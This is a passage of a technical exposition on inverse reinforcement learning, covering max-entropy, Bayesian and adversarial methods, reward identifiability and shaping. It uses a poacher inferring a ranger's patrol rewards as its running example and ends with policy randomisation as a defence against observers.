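Kim and colleagues give a projection version of the algorithm. It keeps a running average of the feature expectations of the policies found so far. In each round, it subtracts this average from the expert's feature expectations, uses the difference as the reward weights, and finds the best policy for those weights. It then moves the average along the straight line towards the new policy's feature expectations, stopping at the point closest to the expert's.

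In the ranger example, the features are visits to A, B and C. A soft-optimal ranger at temperature 1 visits them with frequencies 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. If the poacher starts from the policy "always go to C", the first weights are (0.71, 0.26, −0.96), which make A the best choice. The running average moves to 84% A and 16% C. The next weights are (−0.13, 0.26, −0.13), which favour B, and the weights after that are (0.06, 0.03, −0.09), which favour A again. The mixture of policies approaches the ranger's patrols, but the weights only show which site the mixture currently visits less often than the ranger does.

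Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their method may never recover the expert's reward function. A poacher who wants to know what the sites are worth needs a rule that selects one reward.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied such a rule. Many different mixtures of behaviour can match the same feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would express a preference among paths that the feature counts do not support. When the dynamics are deterministic, each path ζ then has the probability

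$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where f_ζ is the path's feature counts, θ is the reward weights and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

The observer looks for the θ that makes the recorded paths most probable. Differentiating the logarithm of that probability gives

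$$\nabla L(\theta)=\text{observed feature counts}-\text{feature counts predicted from }\theta.$$

The observer raises its reward estimate for places the agent visits more often than that estimate predicts and lowers it for places the agent visits less often. When the gradient reaches zero, the predicted visit counts equal the observed ones, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. With deterministic dynamics the problem is convex, so following the gradient cannot end at a solution that is only locally best.

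Suppose the poacher has watched long enough to know the frequencies 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and starts by assuming that all three sites are worth zero. Under that assumption, each site would get a third of the visits, so the first gradient is (0.372, −0.074, −0.298). In each round, the poacher adds twice the gradient to the estimated rewards.

| Round | Estimated A minus B | Estimated B minus C | Predicted visits to A, B, C | Gradient |
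|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | (0.372, −0.074, −0.298) |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 59.8%, 24.5%, 15.7% | (0.107, 0.014, −0.121) |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 66.4%, 22.6%, 11.0% | (0.041, 0.033, −0.075) |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 69.2%, 23.9%, 6.9% | (0.014, 0.020, −0.034) |
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.63 | 69.9%, 25.2%, 4.9% | (0.006, 0.008, −0.014) |

By round 50, both differences are within 0.01 of the true values, 1 and 2. The estimate for C takes longest because the ranger rarely goes there. In round 10, the predicted share of visits to C is just 1.4 percentage points too high, but the estimated reward gap between B and C is 0.37 too small. Small errors in the frequency of a rare action therefore cause large errors in the reward, which matters when the poacher has only a few weeks of data.

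The recovered rewards approach (1.33, 0.33, −1.67), which is (3, 2, 0) with 5/3 subtracted from each. The gradient always sums to zero, so the estimates still sum to zero, as they did at the start. The differences between them are right only if the poacher uses the right temperature.

With many states, the predicted counts are hard to compute because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the paths by making two passes over the states. For each state and action, the backward pass adds up the exponentiated rewards of all paths that continue from there. The ratios of these totals give the action probabilities. The forward pass starts from the agent's initial state and uses those probabilities to calculate how often the agent will visit each state.

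### Learning what taxi drivers care about

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and over 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as a decision process with more than 300,000 road segments as states, and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns. They fitted the feature weights on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

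Given only the start and end of a trip, the most likely route under the recovered reward covered 78.8% of the distance the driver actually drove. The figure was 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier IRL method, maximum margin planning. The weights also showed how drivers make trade-offs. For example, they included a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads.

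Ziebart and colleagues also used the recovered costs to infer where a driver was going from the first part of a trip. For a driver who has gone from A to B, the probability of each destination is

$$P(\text{dest}\mid A\to B)\;\propto\;\frac{\sum_{\zeta:\,B\to\text{dest}}\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{\sum_{\zeta:\,A\to\text{dest}}\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}\;P(\text{dest}).$$

The fraction is high if the driver's progress has made the destination easier to reach. In one example with five possible destinations, a driver headed west, which almost ruled out the three in the east. The other two split the remaining probability, mainly according to how often drivers went to each. This is a candidate-reward problem. The observer used other people's trips to learn the route preferences that all drivers share, and then needed only part of one new trip to narrow down the driver's secret destination.

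### When outcomes are partly random

Ziebart and colleagues' formula for random dynamics is an approximation that can give wrong results. It multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the random outcomes along it, which in effect gives the agent credit for good luck.

Suppose a risky road leads to a site worth 4 half the time and a site worth 0 otherwise, while a safe road always leads to a site worth 2. Both roads are worth 2 on average, so a soft-optimal ranger at temperature 1 takes each half the time. The 2008 formula gives the risky road a weight of ½(e⁴ + e⁰) ≈ 27.8 and the safe road a weight of e² ≈ 7.4, so it predicts that the ranger takes the risky road 79% of the time. A poacher who saw equal numbers of trips on each road and used the formula would conclude that the safe site was worth 3.3.

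*Maximum causal entropy* IRL, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey published in 2010, fixes this. The probability it assigns to each action depends only on what the agent could know at that moment, and it averages over later outcomes before exponentiating. The resulting policy is the soft-optimal policy from the first section, and the gradient is still the observed counts minus the predicted ones.

### Probabilities over rewards

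All the methods so far return one reward, one policy or a set of possibilities. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return a probability for every reward function. The observer supplies a *prior*, a judgement of how likely each reward function was before seeing any behaviour, and updates it with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(R\mid\text{behaviour})\;\propto\;P(R)\,\exp\Big(\alpha\sum_i Q^{*}(s_i,a_i;R)\Big)\Big/Z(R).$$

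Q* is the Q-value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and Z(R) makes the probabilities of the possible actions sum to one. α is the observer's confidence that the agent chooses well, and corresponds to one divided by the temperature.

The prior lets the poacher use outside knowledge. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, one concentrated near zero if most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at both extremes if the agent probably has a few valuable goals. They also show that, when the observer knows the complete policy of an optimal agent, Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the most probable reward under a particular prior concentrated near zero, so the penalty λ in the linear program is in effect a prior.

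The poacher who saw the record A, A, B, A and assigned 88% probability to the reward (3, 2, 0) and 12% to (2, 3, 0) was doing Bayesian IRL. The probability-weighted average of these rewards is (2.88, 2.12, 0). Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for this average reward minimises the expected loss of return, so an observer who has to act can use the average. An observer planning an ambush may care more about the 12% chance that the reward is (2, 3, 0).

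With continuous rewards, the observer cannot list every possible reward function and has to draw samples. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves between neighbouring reward functions on a grid, accepting or rejecting each move according to how probable the new reward is. It keeps track of the best policy as it goes to avoid solving the whole decision problem again at each step. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a sampler that moves through Q-values instead. Computing a reward from Q-values is much easier than the reverse. This sampler scales better than PolicyWalk and handles continuous state spaces.

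The likelihood in Bayesian IRL differs slightly from the soft-optimal rule, because Q* is calculated as if the agent makes no random choices after the current one. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. A model based on Q* gives the separate route a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/4, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each route 1/3. On the taxi data, the probability of a driver's actual route was, by geometric mean, about 2.9 times as high under the maximum-entropy model as under the Q*-based model. The models' single most likely routes were closer in accuracy, matching 78.8% of the distance for the maximum-entropy model and 77.3% for the Q*-based model.

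### Larger problems

The methods above must solve the agent's decision problem once for every reward the observer tries, which becomes very slow for a robot with continuous joint angles. Two families of methods use neural networks to reduce this work.

*Adversarial IRL* trains two networks against each other. One is a policy that tries to imitate the expert. The other is a discriminator that estimates whether an action came from the expert or the imitator, using the formula

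$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where π is the imitator's policy and f is a learned score that serves as the imitator's reward. As the imitator improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences. For the ranger, the best possible discriminator has exp f equal to the ranger's own visit frequencies. The scores are then (−0.35, −1.35, −3.35), with differences of 1 and 2 again.

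When an action affects the future, f also contains the value of the state it leads to. Adversarial IRL therefore splits f into a reward and a separate potential-shaping term, and returns the reward. The related method generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) matches the expert's occupancy measure without this split, and returns mainly a policy.

*IQ-Learn* removes the contest. For any Q-values at temperature 1, we can calculate the reward that would produce them by subtracting the expected future value:

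$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The observer can therefore fit Q-values to the recorded actions and calculate the reward afterwards. Kang shows that the main part of IQ-Learn's objective is the average log-probability of the expert's actions. Many Q-functions score equally well on this measure, and a penalty on large rewards selects one of them. Kang points out that this choice reflects the penalty rather than any evidence about the true reward.

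Random dynamics cause another problem for an observer who has only a log of past behaviour. Suppose a reset leads half the time to a state worth 100 and half the time to one worth 60. With γ at 0.9, the expected future value is 72, but each recorded reset gives either 90 or 54. Even the correct Q-value then has a squared error of 18² = 324, so minimising the squared error can favour wrong Q-values that bring the values of the next states closer together. Kang describes GLADIUS, a method that trains a second network to predict the average future value and uses the prediction to subtract this extra error. GLADIUS also requires the observer to know the reward of one action in each state. Under some further conditions, it then recovers the rewards of the other actions without a model of the dynamics.

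*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification And A Few Regressions* simplifies the task further by showing that the maximum-likelihood solution for a soft-optimal agent satisfies a linear equation. An observer can estimate the policy with an ordinary classifier that predicts actions from states, then solve the equation with a few regressions. This lets an observer with no experience of reinforcement learning perform IRL using standard statistical software.

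### Rewards written as code

A reward function represented by a neural network is hard to read, even for the observer who trained it. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward function as a short Python program. The model writes a first set of programs based on some of the expert's trajectories. Each program gets a fitness score, based on the adversarial IRL discriminator, for giving high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to those of a random agent. The language model then revises the fitter programs, using examples of states they scored wrongly, and only the best programs go on to the next round. *GRACE* can also train an agent on the best program and add the agent's behaviour to the negative examples, which exposes loopholes in the reward.

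They tested this on BabyAI, a set of maze tasks such as opening two doors in order, and on simulated robots that learn to move. They gave the language models no description of the environment or its code. On the mazes, eight expert trajectories per task were enough to produce programs that scored every held-out expert state above every negative one.

The harder test is whether a new agent can learn the task from the recovered reward. The table compares agents trained on the true reward, on GRACE's reward and with GAIL. GAIL had 2,000 expert trajectories for each maze task and 200 for each robot. GRACE's robot results were produced with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open-weight model.

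| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: open two doors (success rate) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Maze: open the matching door (success rate) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Maze: many tasks at once (success rate) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Hopper robot (return) | 2,212 | 2,106 | 2,056 |
| Ant robot (return) | 6,239 | 6,085 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid robot (return) | 6,455 | 5,921 | 6,521 |

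For most of these tasks, GRACE's reward was nearly as useful as the true one. An exception was the matching-door task, where the reward program separated expert states from negative ones perfectly, but agents trained on it succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward. This suggests that separating expert states from negative ones is easier than recovering a reward that works as well as the original.

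GRACE also had an advantage in the mazes because each run ends when the agent succeeds. The researchers counted only the last state of each expert run as a positive example. A poacher watching a ranger has no such marker of success. Sapora and colleagues also suspect that the language model struggled with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid robot's body, and they expect neural networks to remain better for inputs such as images.

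Readable code helps an observer with a specific question. A poacher with GRACE's output could look for the line that mentions site B and change it to see what difference that makes.

### Telling an opponent's strategies apart

Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, applied IRL to 36 simulated battles in a combat game between a red force of 12 and a blue force of 11. Red always attacked head-on, while blue assaulted in 12 battles, flanked in 13 and fell back in 11. The researchers recorded every player's position and health every three seconds and tried to work out which strategy blue, the opponent, was following.

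They used a version of Abbeel and Ng's projection method, with features based on a player's distances from friends and enemies and on the angles between the two forces. The method produces a series of rewards, so they kept the one whose best policy came closest to the observed behaviour. They then trained a classifier on the recovered rewards from 35 battles, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every battle. This classifier identified 72% of the strategies correctly. A classifier trained directly on the feature expectations identified 61%, and always guessing the most common strategy would have scored 36%.

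The gap between 72% and 61% is only four of the 36 battles, so it is weak evidence that rewards reveal more than a good summary of behaviour. The results are much better evidence that the observer could identify the strategy at all. When the researchers grouped the rewards without using the strategy labels, 82% of the fallback battles landed in one group and 80% of the assaults and flanking moves in another. The remaining seven battles formed a third, mixed group. In all seven, the forces had started very close together, and units often died before they could carry out their orders, so their behaviour depended less on the strategy.

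## What behaviour cannot reveal about a reward

Premise (a) of the leak argument is that what the observer wants to know is the same under every reward that fits the agent's behaviour. Infinitely many rewards fit any behaviour, even when the observer knows the agent's whole policy, so whether the premise holds depends on how those rewards differ.

### Rewards that explain everything

If the reward is zero for every action in every state, all policies are equally good, so a zero reward explains anything an optimal agent does. So does a reward that is 1 when the agent does what the observer saw it do and 0 otherwise. A poacher could use either reward to explain any patrol without learning anything about the animals.

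Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a zero reward fits an agent's behaviour no matter how many environments it is observed in. An agent with zero reward cares about nothing, so it may do anything, including exactly what an agent with some other reward would do. A method that always recognised the zero reward would therefore sometimes be wrong about the other agent. They only require a method to get the reward right for agents that do care about something.

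This problem mostly disappears if the agent is soft-optimal. Such an agent would take every action equally often if its reward were zero, so an observer who sees it favour one action can rule out a zero reward.

### Changes that leave the policy order intact

Other ambiguities affect both kinds of agent. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policy. For example, multiplying every reward by 2 doubles the value of every policy, and adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every policy by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. Neither change affects which of two policies is better.

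The third change is potential shaping. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose a ranger works at two sites, X and Y, and decides each day whether to stay or move. The discount factor is 0.9. The last column below shows the reward after shaping with a potential of 0 at X and 10 at Y.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
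|---|---|---|
| Stay at X | 0 | 0 |
| Move from X to Y | −4 | 5 |
| Stay at Y | 1 | 0 |
| Move from Y to X | 0 | −10 |

With the original reward, staying at Y forever is worth 10, so moving there from X is worth −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. Staying at X is worth 0. With the shaped reward, staying at Y is worth 0, moving there from X is worth 5, and staying at X is still worth 0. In both cases the best policy is to go to Y and stay there.

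To see why shaping never changes a comparison between policies, add up the shaping terms along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second step subtracts it. The same happens to every later potential, so only the starting state's potential remains. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. In the example, it lowers all values from Y by 10 and leaves all values from X unchanged. Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too.

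Other bonuses don't cancel this way. Klassen cites an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the bonus had come from a potential, the bicycle would have lost as much driving away from the goal as it gained driving towards it. Ng and colleagues prove that, unless we know more about the environment, any change to the reward other than scaling, constants and shaping can make an optimal policy suboptimal.

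The argument also covers soft-optimal agents, because their entropy bonus depends only on the policy, so shaping still changes every policy's total by the same amount. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) works out this extension. Scaling the rewards, however, does change a soft-optimal agent's policy, as it did when the rewards went from (3, 2, 0) to (30, 20, 0).

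### What a soft-optimal policy determines

For a soft-optimal agent, shaping is the only ambiguity left in a reward that depends on the state and action. The soft-optimal rule says that Q(s,a) = V(s) + τ log π(a|s), where V(s) is the value of the state including future entropy bonuses. The Q-value is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Combining the two gives

$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right].$$

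An observer who knows the policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature knows everything on the right-hand side except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function of the state. For each choice of V, the formula gives exactly one reward, and an agent with that reward follows the observed policy. Changing V changes the reward only by potential shaping, so all the rewards that fit the policy are shaped versions of one another.

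We can check this by counting. A machine in the network example has four states and three actions, so its reward function consists of 12 numbers. In each state the policy gives three probabilities that sum to one, so only two are independent, which makes eight in all. The four missing numbers are the values of the four states.

The observer can't see how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much comes from where it leads. At temperature 1, the two-site ranger moves to Y on 44% of days at X and stays on 99% of days at Y. The original and shaped rewards both produce these same percentages, but the original reward penalizes the trip, which the ranger makes to be at Y, while the shaped reward comes from the trip itself.

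Economists had already proved the corresponding theorem for dynamic discrete choice, the model that attributes an agent's apparent randomness to private shocks. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) show that if an observer of a two-period model fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future worth of one reference action, the observer can work out all the other rewards. Fixing these differently gives other rewards that fit the data equally well.

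The discount factor is on that list because an observer can't infer it from behaviour either. Setting V to zero in the formula gives the reward τ log π(a|s), which is the temperature times the log of the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. With that reward, the future is worth zero from every state, so an agent that ignores the future behaves the same as one that plans years ahead.

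Kang shows that adversarial IRL runs into the same limit. Kang's guarantee that its split between reward and shaping recovers the true reward, up to a constant, requires four conditions:

- the reward depends only on the state;
- the dynamics are deterministic;
- the states are sufficiently connected and the data cover them;
- training reaches its exact optimum.

### What the observer can still predict

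The poacher may not need to resolve this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues treat the ambiguity as harmless for a given use of the reward if every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same result. Shaping preserves all comparisons between policies, so an observer of a soft-optimal agent learns the full ranking of policies for that environment. Premise (a) therefore holds for questions such as which site is best or second best, and whether one patrol plan is better than another.

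If the agent is optimal, its behaviour answers fewer questions about the reward. Suppose we raise the reward for moving from Y to X from 0 to 5. Leaving Y is then worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, still less than the 10 for staying, so an optimal ranger behaves as before. But the policy order has changed. Starting from X, shuttling between the sites was worth −21, much less than staying at X, and is now worth 2.6, which is more than staying. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy that takes every optimal action with positive probability reveals the set of optimal policies and nothing more about the reward.

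Knowing the policy order may no longer be enough to predict behaviour when the discount factor changes, just as it wasn't after the upgrade to the machine's reset. At a discount factor of 0.5, staying at Y forever earns only 2 under the original reward. Moving there from X is then worth −4 + 0.5 × 2 = −3, so the ranger stays at X. Under the shaped reward, moving is still worth 5, so the ranger goes to Y. An observer who knows only how the policies rank at 0.9 therefore can't predict the best action at 0.5.

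An observer can still predict how the agent would respond to some changes, though. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) worked out which predictions are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour. An observer can predict the effect of adding a known amount to a reward, or of removing an action from the agent's options. The effects of other changes to the reward, such as percentage changes, are predictable only under restrictive conditions, and the effects of changes to the dynamics generally are not. The next table applies these results to an optimal ranger at X.

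| Change | With the original reward | With the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes to Y | Goes to Y |
| Moving to Y earns 6 less | Stays at X | Stays at X |
| The ranger may no longer try to move to Y | Stays at X | Stays at X |
| The reward for moving to Y triples | Stays at X | Goes to Y |
| Attempts to move to Y always fail | Stays at X | Keeps trying |
| The discount factor falls to 0.5 | Stays at X | Goes to Y |

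The third and fifth rows both involve a closed road, but they differ for the observer. If a sign forbids the trip, the ranger loses that option and both rewards lead to the same prediction. If a landslide blocks the road and there is no sign, the ranger can still attempt the trip, and each failed attempt earns −4 under the original reward and 5 under the shaped one.

This is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which holds for any dynamics, because their shaping term depends on where the agent actually ends up. A failed attempt, which ends at X, would therefore earn −4 under both rewards. An observer who computes r(s,a) from a policy instead gets only one number for each action, averaged over the outcomes in the old environment, and carries that number into the new one.

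Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that the problem matters in practice when they studied a model of American farmland. In the model, owners decide each year whether to plant crops, and they pay a cost when they switch. In an earlier paper, Scott had set some of the switching costs to zero to get a unique answer. Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead added data on land prices. The price of a field measures its value in its current state, which is the V that choices do not determine. The price data led them to reject Scott's assumption that those costs were zero.

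Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns. But when the researchers raised the cost of replanting crops, as a tax on fertiliser would, the two versions predicted different responses, even in opposite directions. Some policy questions can therefore be answered reliably even when the reward is ambiguous, but an observer has to check each one.

### Filling the gap with outside knowledge

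Land prices are one way to supply the missing information. Another is to know the reward for one action in each state, as GLADIUS requires. Kang's example is a classic study of bus maintenance, where the known action is replacing the engine and its reward is minus the price of a new one.

The two-site example shows why this works. Once we fix the constant by setting the reward for staying at X to 0, every reward that fits the soft-optimal ranger's policy at a discount factor of 0.9 has the form

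$$\left(0,\;\;-4+0.9k,\;\;1-0.1k,\;\;-k\right),$$

with the actions in the same order as in the first table and k the potential of Y relative to X. The shaped reward has k = 10. If the poacher finds out that moving back from Y to X earns nothing, k must be 0, and the poacher knows all four rewards.

A wrong guess at this step affects all the other estimates. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated firms that decide when to enter and leave a market. If the observer wrongly assumes that running a firm has no fixed costs, they overestimate its profits. They must then overestimate the cost of entry to explain why more firms don't enter, and the money a firm recovers when it closes to explain why some leave. The resulting model fits the firms' behaviour perfectly. But if a subsidy pays a percentage of entry costs, the model overestimates how many firms will enter and leave, because it makes repeated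 entry and exit look profitable.

### Watching the agent under a second set of conditions

Observers don't have to guess if they can watch the agent, or another agent with the same reward, under different conditions. Suppose the poacher also observes the soft-optimal ranger's policy at a discount factor of 0.5. The rewards that fit this second policy have the form

$$\left(0,\;\;-4+0.5m,\;\;1-0.5m,\;\;-m\right).$$

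The true reward must have both forms. Matching their last entries gives k = m, and matching their second entries then gives 0.9k = 0.5k, so k is zero. Therefore only the original reward, up to an added constant that no behaviour can reveal, fits both policies.

Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Two environments may differ in their dynamics, their discount factors or both. Cao and colleagues call them "value-distinguishing" if the equation

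$$w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[w(s')\mid s,a\right]=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\left[\tilde w(s')\mid s,a\right]\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. The tildes mark the second environment. Each side is the change in reward from potential shaping in one of the environments, so the condition means that no change except an added constant can hide in both. If it holds, the two soft-optimal policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

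Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) gave a test that a computer can run to check whether the reward is identifiable up to a constant, in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer writes the equations for all states and actions as a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable in this sense exactly when the rank is one less than twice the number of states.

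If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. The observer subtracts the transition matrix of each other action from that of the first action and stacks the results. The stack must have a rank one less than the number of states. For the two-site ranger, whose actions are to stay or to switch sites, the difference is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

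Its two rows are the same apart from their signs, so its rank is 1, which is what the test requires.

The condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair met it. So did a pair of 100-square grids that differed only in how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring square, 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other. Meeting the condition doesn't make the answer precise, however. In the two-site example, calculating k involves dividing by the difference between the two discount factors. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the divisor is 0.4, but with 0.9 and 0.89 it is 0.01, which greatly magnifies any error in the estimated policies.

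Rolland and colleagues point out that one agent in a changing environment can provide the same information without a second agent, if its reward stays the same and it adapts. For a ranger, a washed-out bridge or a new road could be enough of a change. The ambiguity therefore offers limited protection. It hides how the ranger would act in a changed environment, but much or all of it may disappear once the environment changes and the poacher sees the new patrols.

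A deadline can have a similar effect. Cao and colleagues consider agents that stop at a fixed time and whose reward function is the same at every step. Suppose the two-site ranger works two-day shifts, starting at X, and nothing afterwards matters. On the second day, the ranger's choices depend only on the immediate rewards, so they reveal that moving from X to Y earns 4 less than staying. On the first day, the choices also reflect how much better it is to start the second day at Y than at X. Together, the choices on the two days determine all four rewards up to a constant, but the poacher has to watch many shifts to estimate the probability of each choice.

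### When more environments are not enough

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many agents the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else. Suppose the ranger's reward includes 5 extra points on rainy days, whatever the ranger does. The ranger's choices don't affect the chance of rain, so an observer cannot infer the bonus from behaviour.

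An observer may not need to know about the rain bonus, because it has no effect on what the ranger does. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for whether the observer can predict an optimal policy in a new environment without identifying the reward. This is possible if and only if watching an agent in the new environment would rule out no further rewards. In a grid where wind pushed agents around, observing four agents, each under a different distribution of winds, was enough to predict behaviour under any other distribution, although the reward remained ambiguous.

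The other example is a firm that invests under random changes in productivity. Observing two firms that faced different amounts of randomness gave a matrix of rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The observer could still predict the behaviour of a third firm that faced much larger random changes. If the observer also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they could determine it exactly from the same two firms, including the constant.

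### Choosing the environment

Amin and Singh give the observer much more power by letting it design the environments in which it watches an optimal agent. They also assume that the agent's reward depends only on the state. Potential shaping is then no longer a problem, because a shaping term usually depends on both the old state and the new one. Any observer can still learn the reward only up to scale and an added constant.

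The algorithm first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states and keeping the winners, as in a knockout tournament. All the pairs in a round fit into one environment, so the number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The algorithm then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst ones.

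With the three sites from earlier, worth 3, 2 and 0, the observer would offer the ranger either B for certain or a gamble between A and C. If the chance of A is 1/2, the gamble is worth 1.5 and the ranger takes B. At 3/4 it is worth 2.25 and the ranger gambles. The ranger takes B again at 5/8 and gambles at 11/16. From these four choices, the observer knows that B's value lies between 62.5% and 68.75% of the way from C's to A's. The true figure is 66.7%, and each further choice halves the range. For d states and a permitted error of ε, the whole procedure takes on the order of log(d/ε) environments.

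Few observers can redesign the world like this, as Amin and Singh acknowledge. They also consider an observer who can only put up walls in a maze. In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x and often passes through square y on the way. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or y is too, but less so. One new arrangement of walls shows that y is rewarding. Another shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

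Amin and Singh's algorithm chooses the walls that are guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of possible rewards, records what the agent does, and repeats. It needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as much. Amin and Singh tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. For comparison, they ran Ng and Russell's linear program on each of 100 random mazes separately, with many settings of its penalty. Even the best combination of maze and penalty got at least one square wrong by more than 5 on average, half the largest reward.

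## How the agent's way of choosing changes the leak

Premise (b) of the leak argument is that the observer knows the agent's decision rule. If it does, how much the reward leaks depends on that rule. An agent that chooses noisily or even badly can reveal more about its reward than one that chooses perfectly.

### Why noise reveals the differences

As we have seen, an optimal ranger who goes to A every day reveals only that no site is better than A. A soft-optimal ranger reveals more. If we divide the probability of one site by that of another and take the logarithm, the soft-optimal formula becomes

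$$\tau\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=r(A)-r(B).$$

At temperature 5, the probabilities for A, B and C are 0.422, 0.346 and 0.232. The logarithm of 0.422/0.346 is 0.2, and that of 0.346/0.232 is 0.4. Multiplying both by 5 gives the true differences, 1 and 2. A poacher who didn't know the temperature couldn't do this multiplication, but could still work out the whole policy order from the 1 to 2 ratio between the logarithms. Raising the temperature shrinks every log-ratio by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same.

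A higher temperature does slow the poacher down, because nearly equal frequencies are harder to tell apart. The next table shows how many bits one day's patrol gives a poacher who starts with two equally likely candidate rewards. The candidates differ in which site is best in the first column of results, and in which is second best in the second.

| Ranger's decision rule | (3, 2, 0) or (2, 3, 0)? | (3, 2, 0) or (3, 0, 2)? |
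|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 0 |
| Soft-optimal, temperature 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Soft-optimal, temperature 1 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Soft-optimal, temperature 5 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| Uniformly random | 0 | 0 |

An optimal ranger's choices let the poacher answer the first question on the first day, but never the second. Some noise in the choices helps the poacher answer the second question, while a lot of noise slows down both answers. A ranger reveals nothing only by completely ignoring the rewards, and then earns 1.67 a day instead of 3.

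### Randomising on purpose

Security planners had a reason to randomise before IRL became a concern. *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006) considers drones that watch over food convoys in a humanitarian crisis. An unknown adversary can observe the drones and may have stolen their policy. If the policy is deterministic, the adversary knows exactly where each drone will go next.

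Their solution is to make the policy as random as possible without losing too much reward. The agent chooses the policy with the highest entropy among those whose expected return is at least some floor:

$$\max_{\pi}\;H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{return}]\ge E_{\min}.$$

Here H(π) adds up the entropy of the agent's choice in each state, weighted by how often the agent visits that state.

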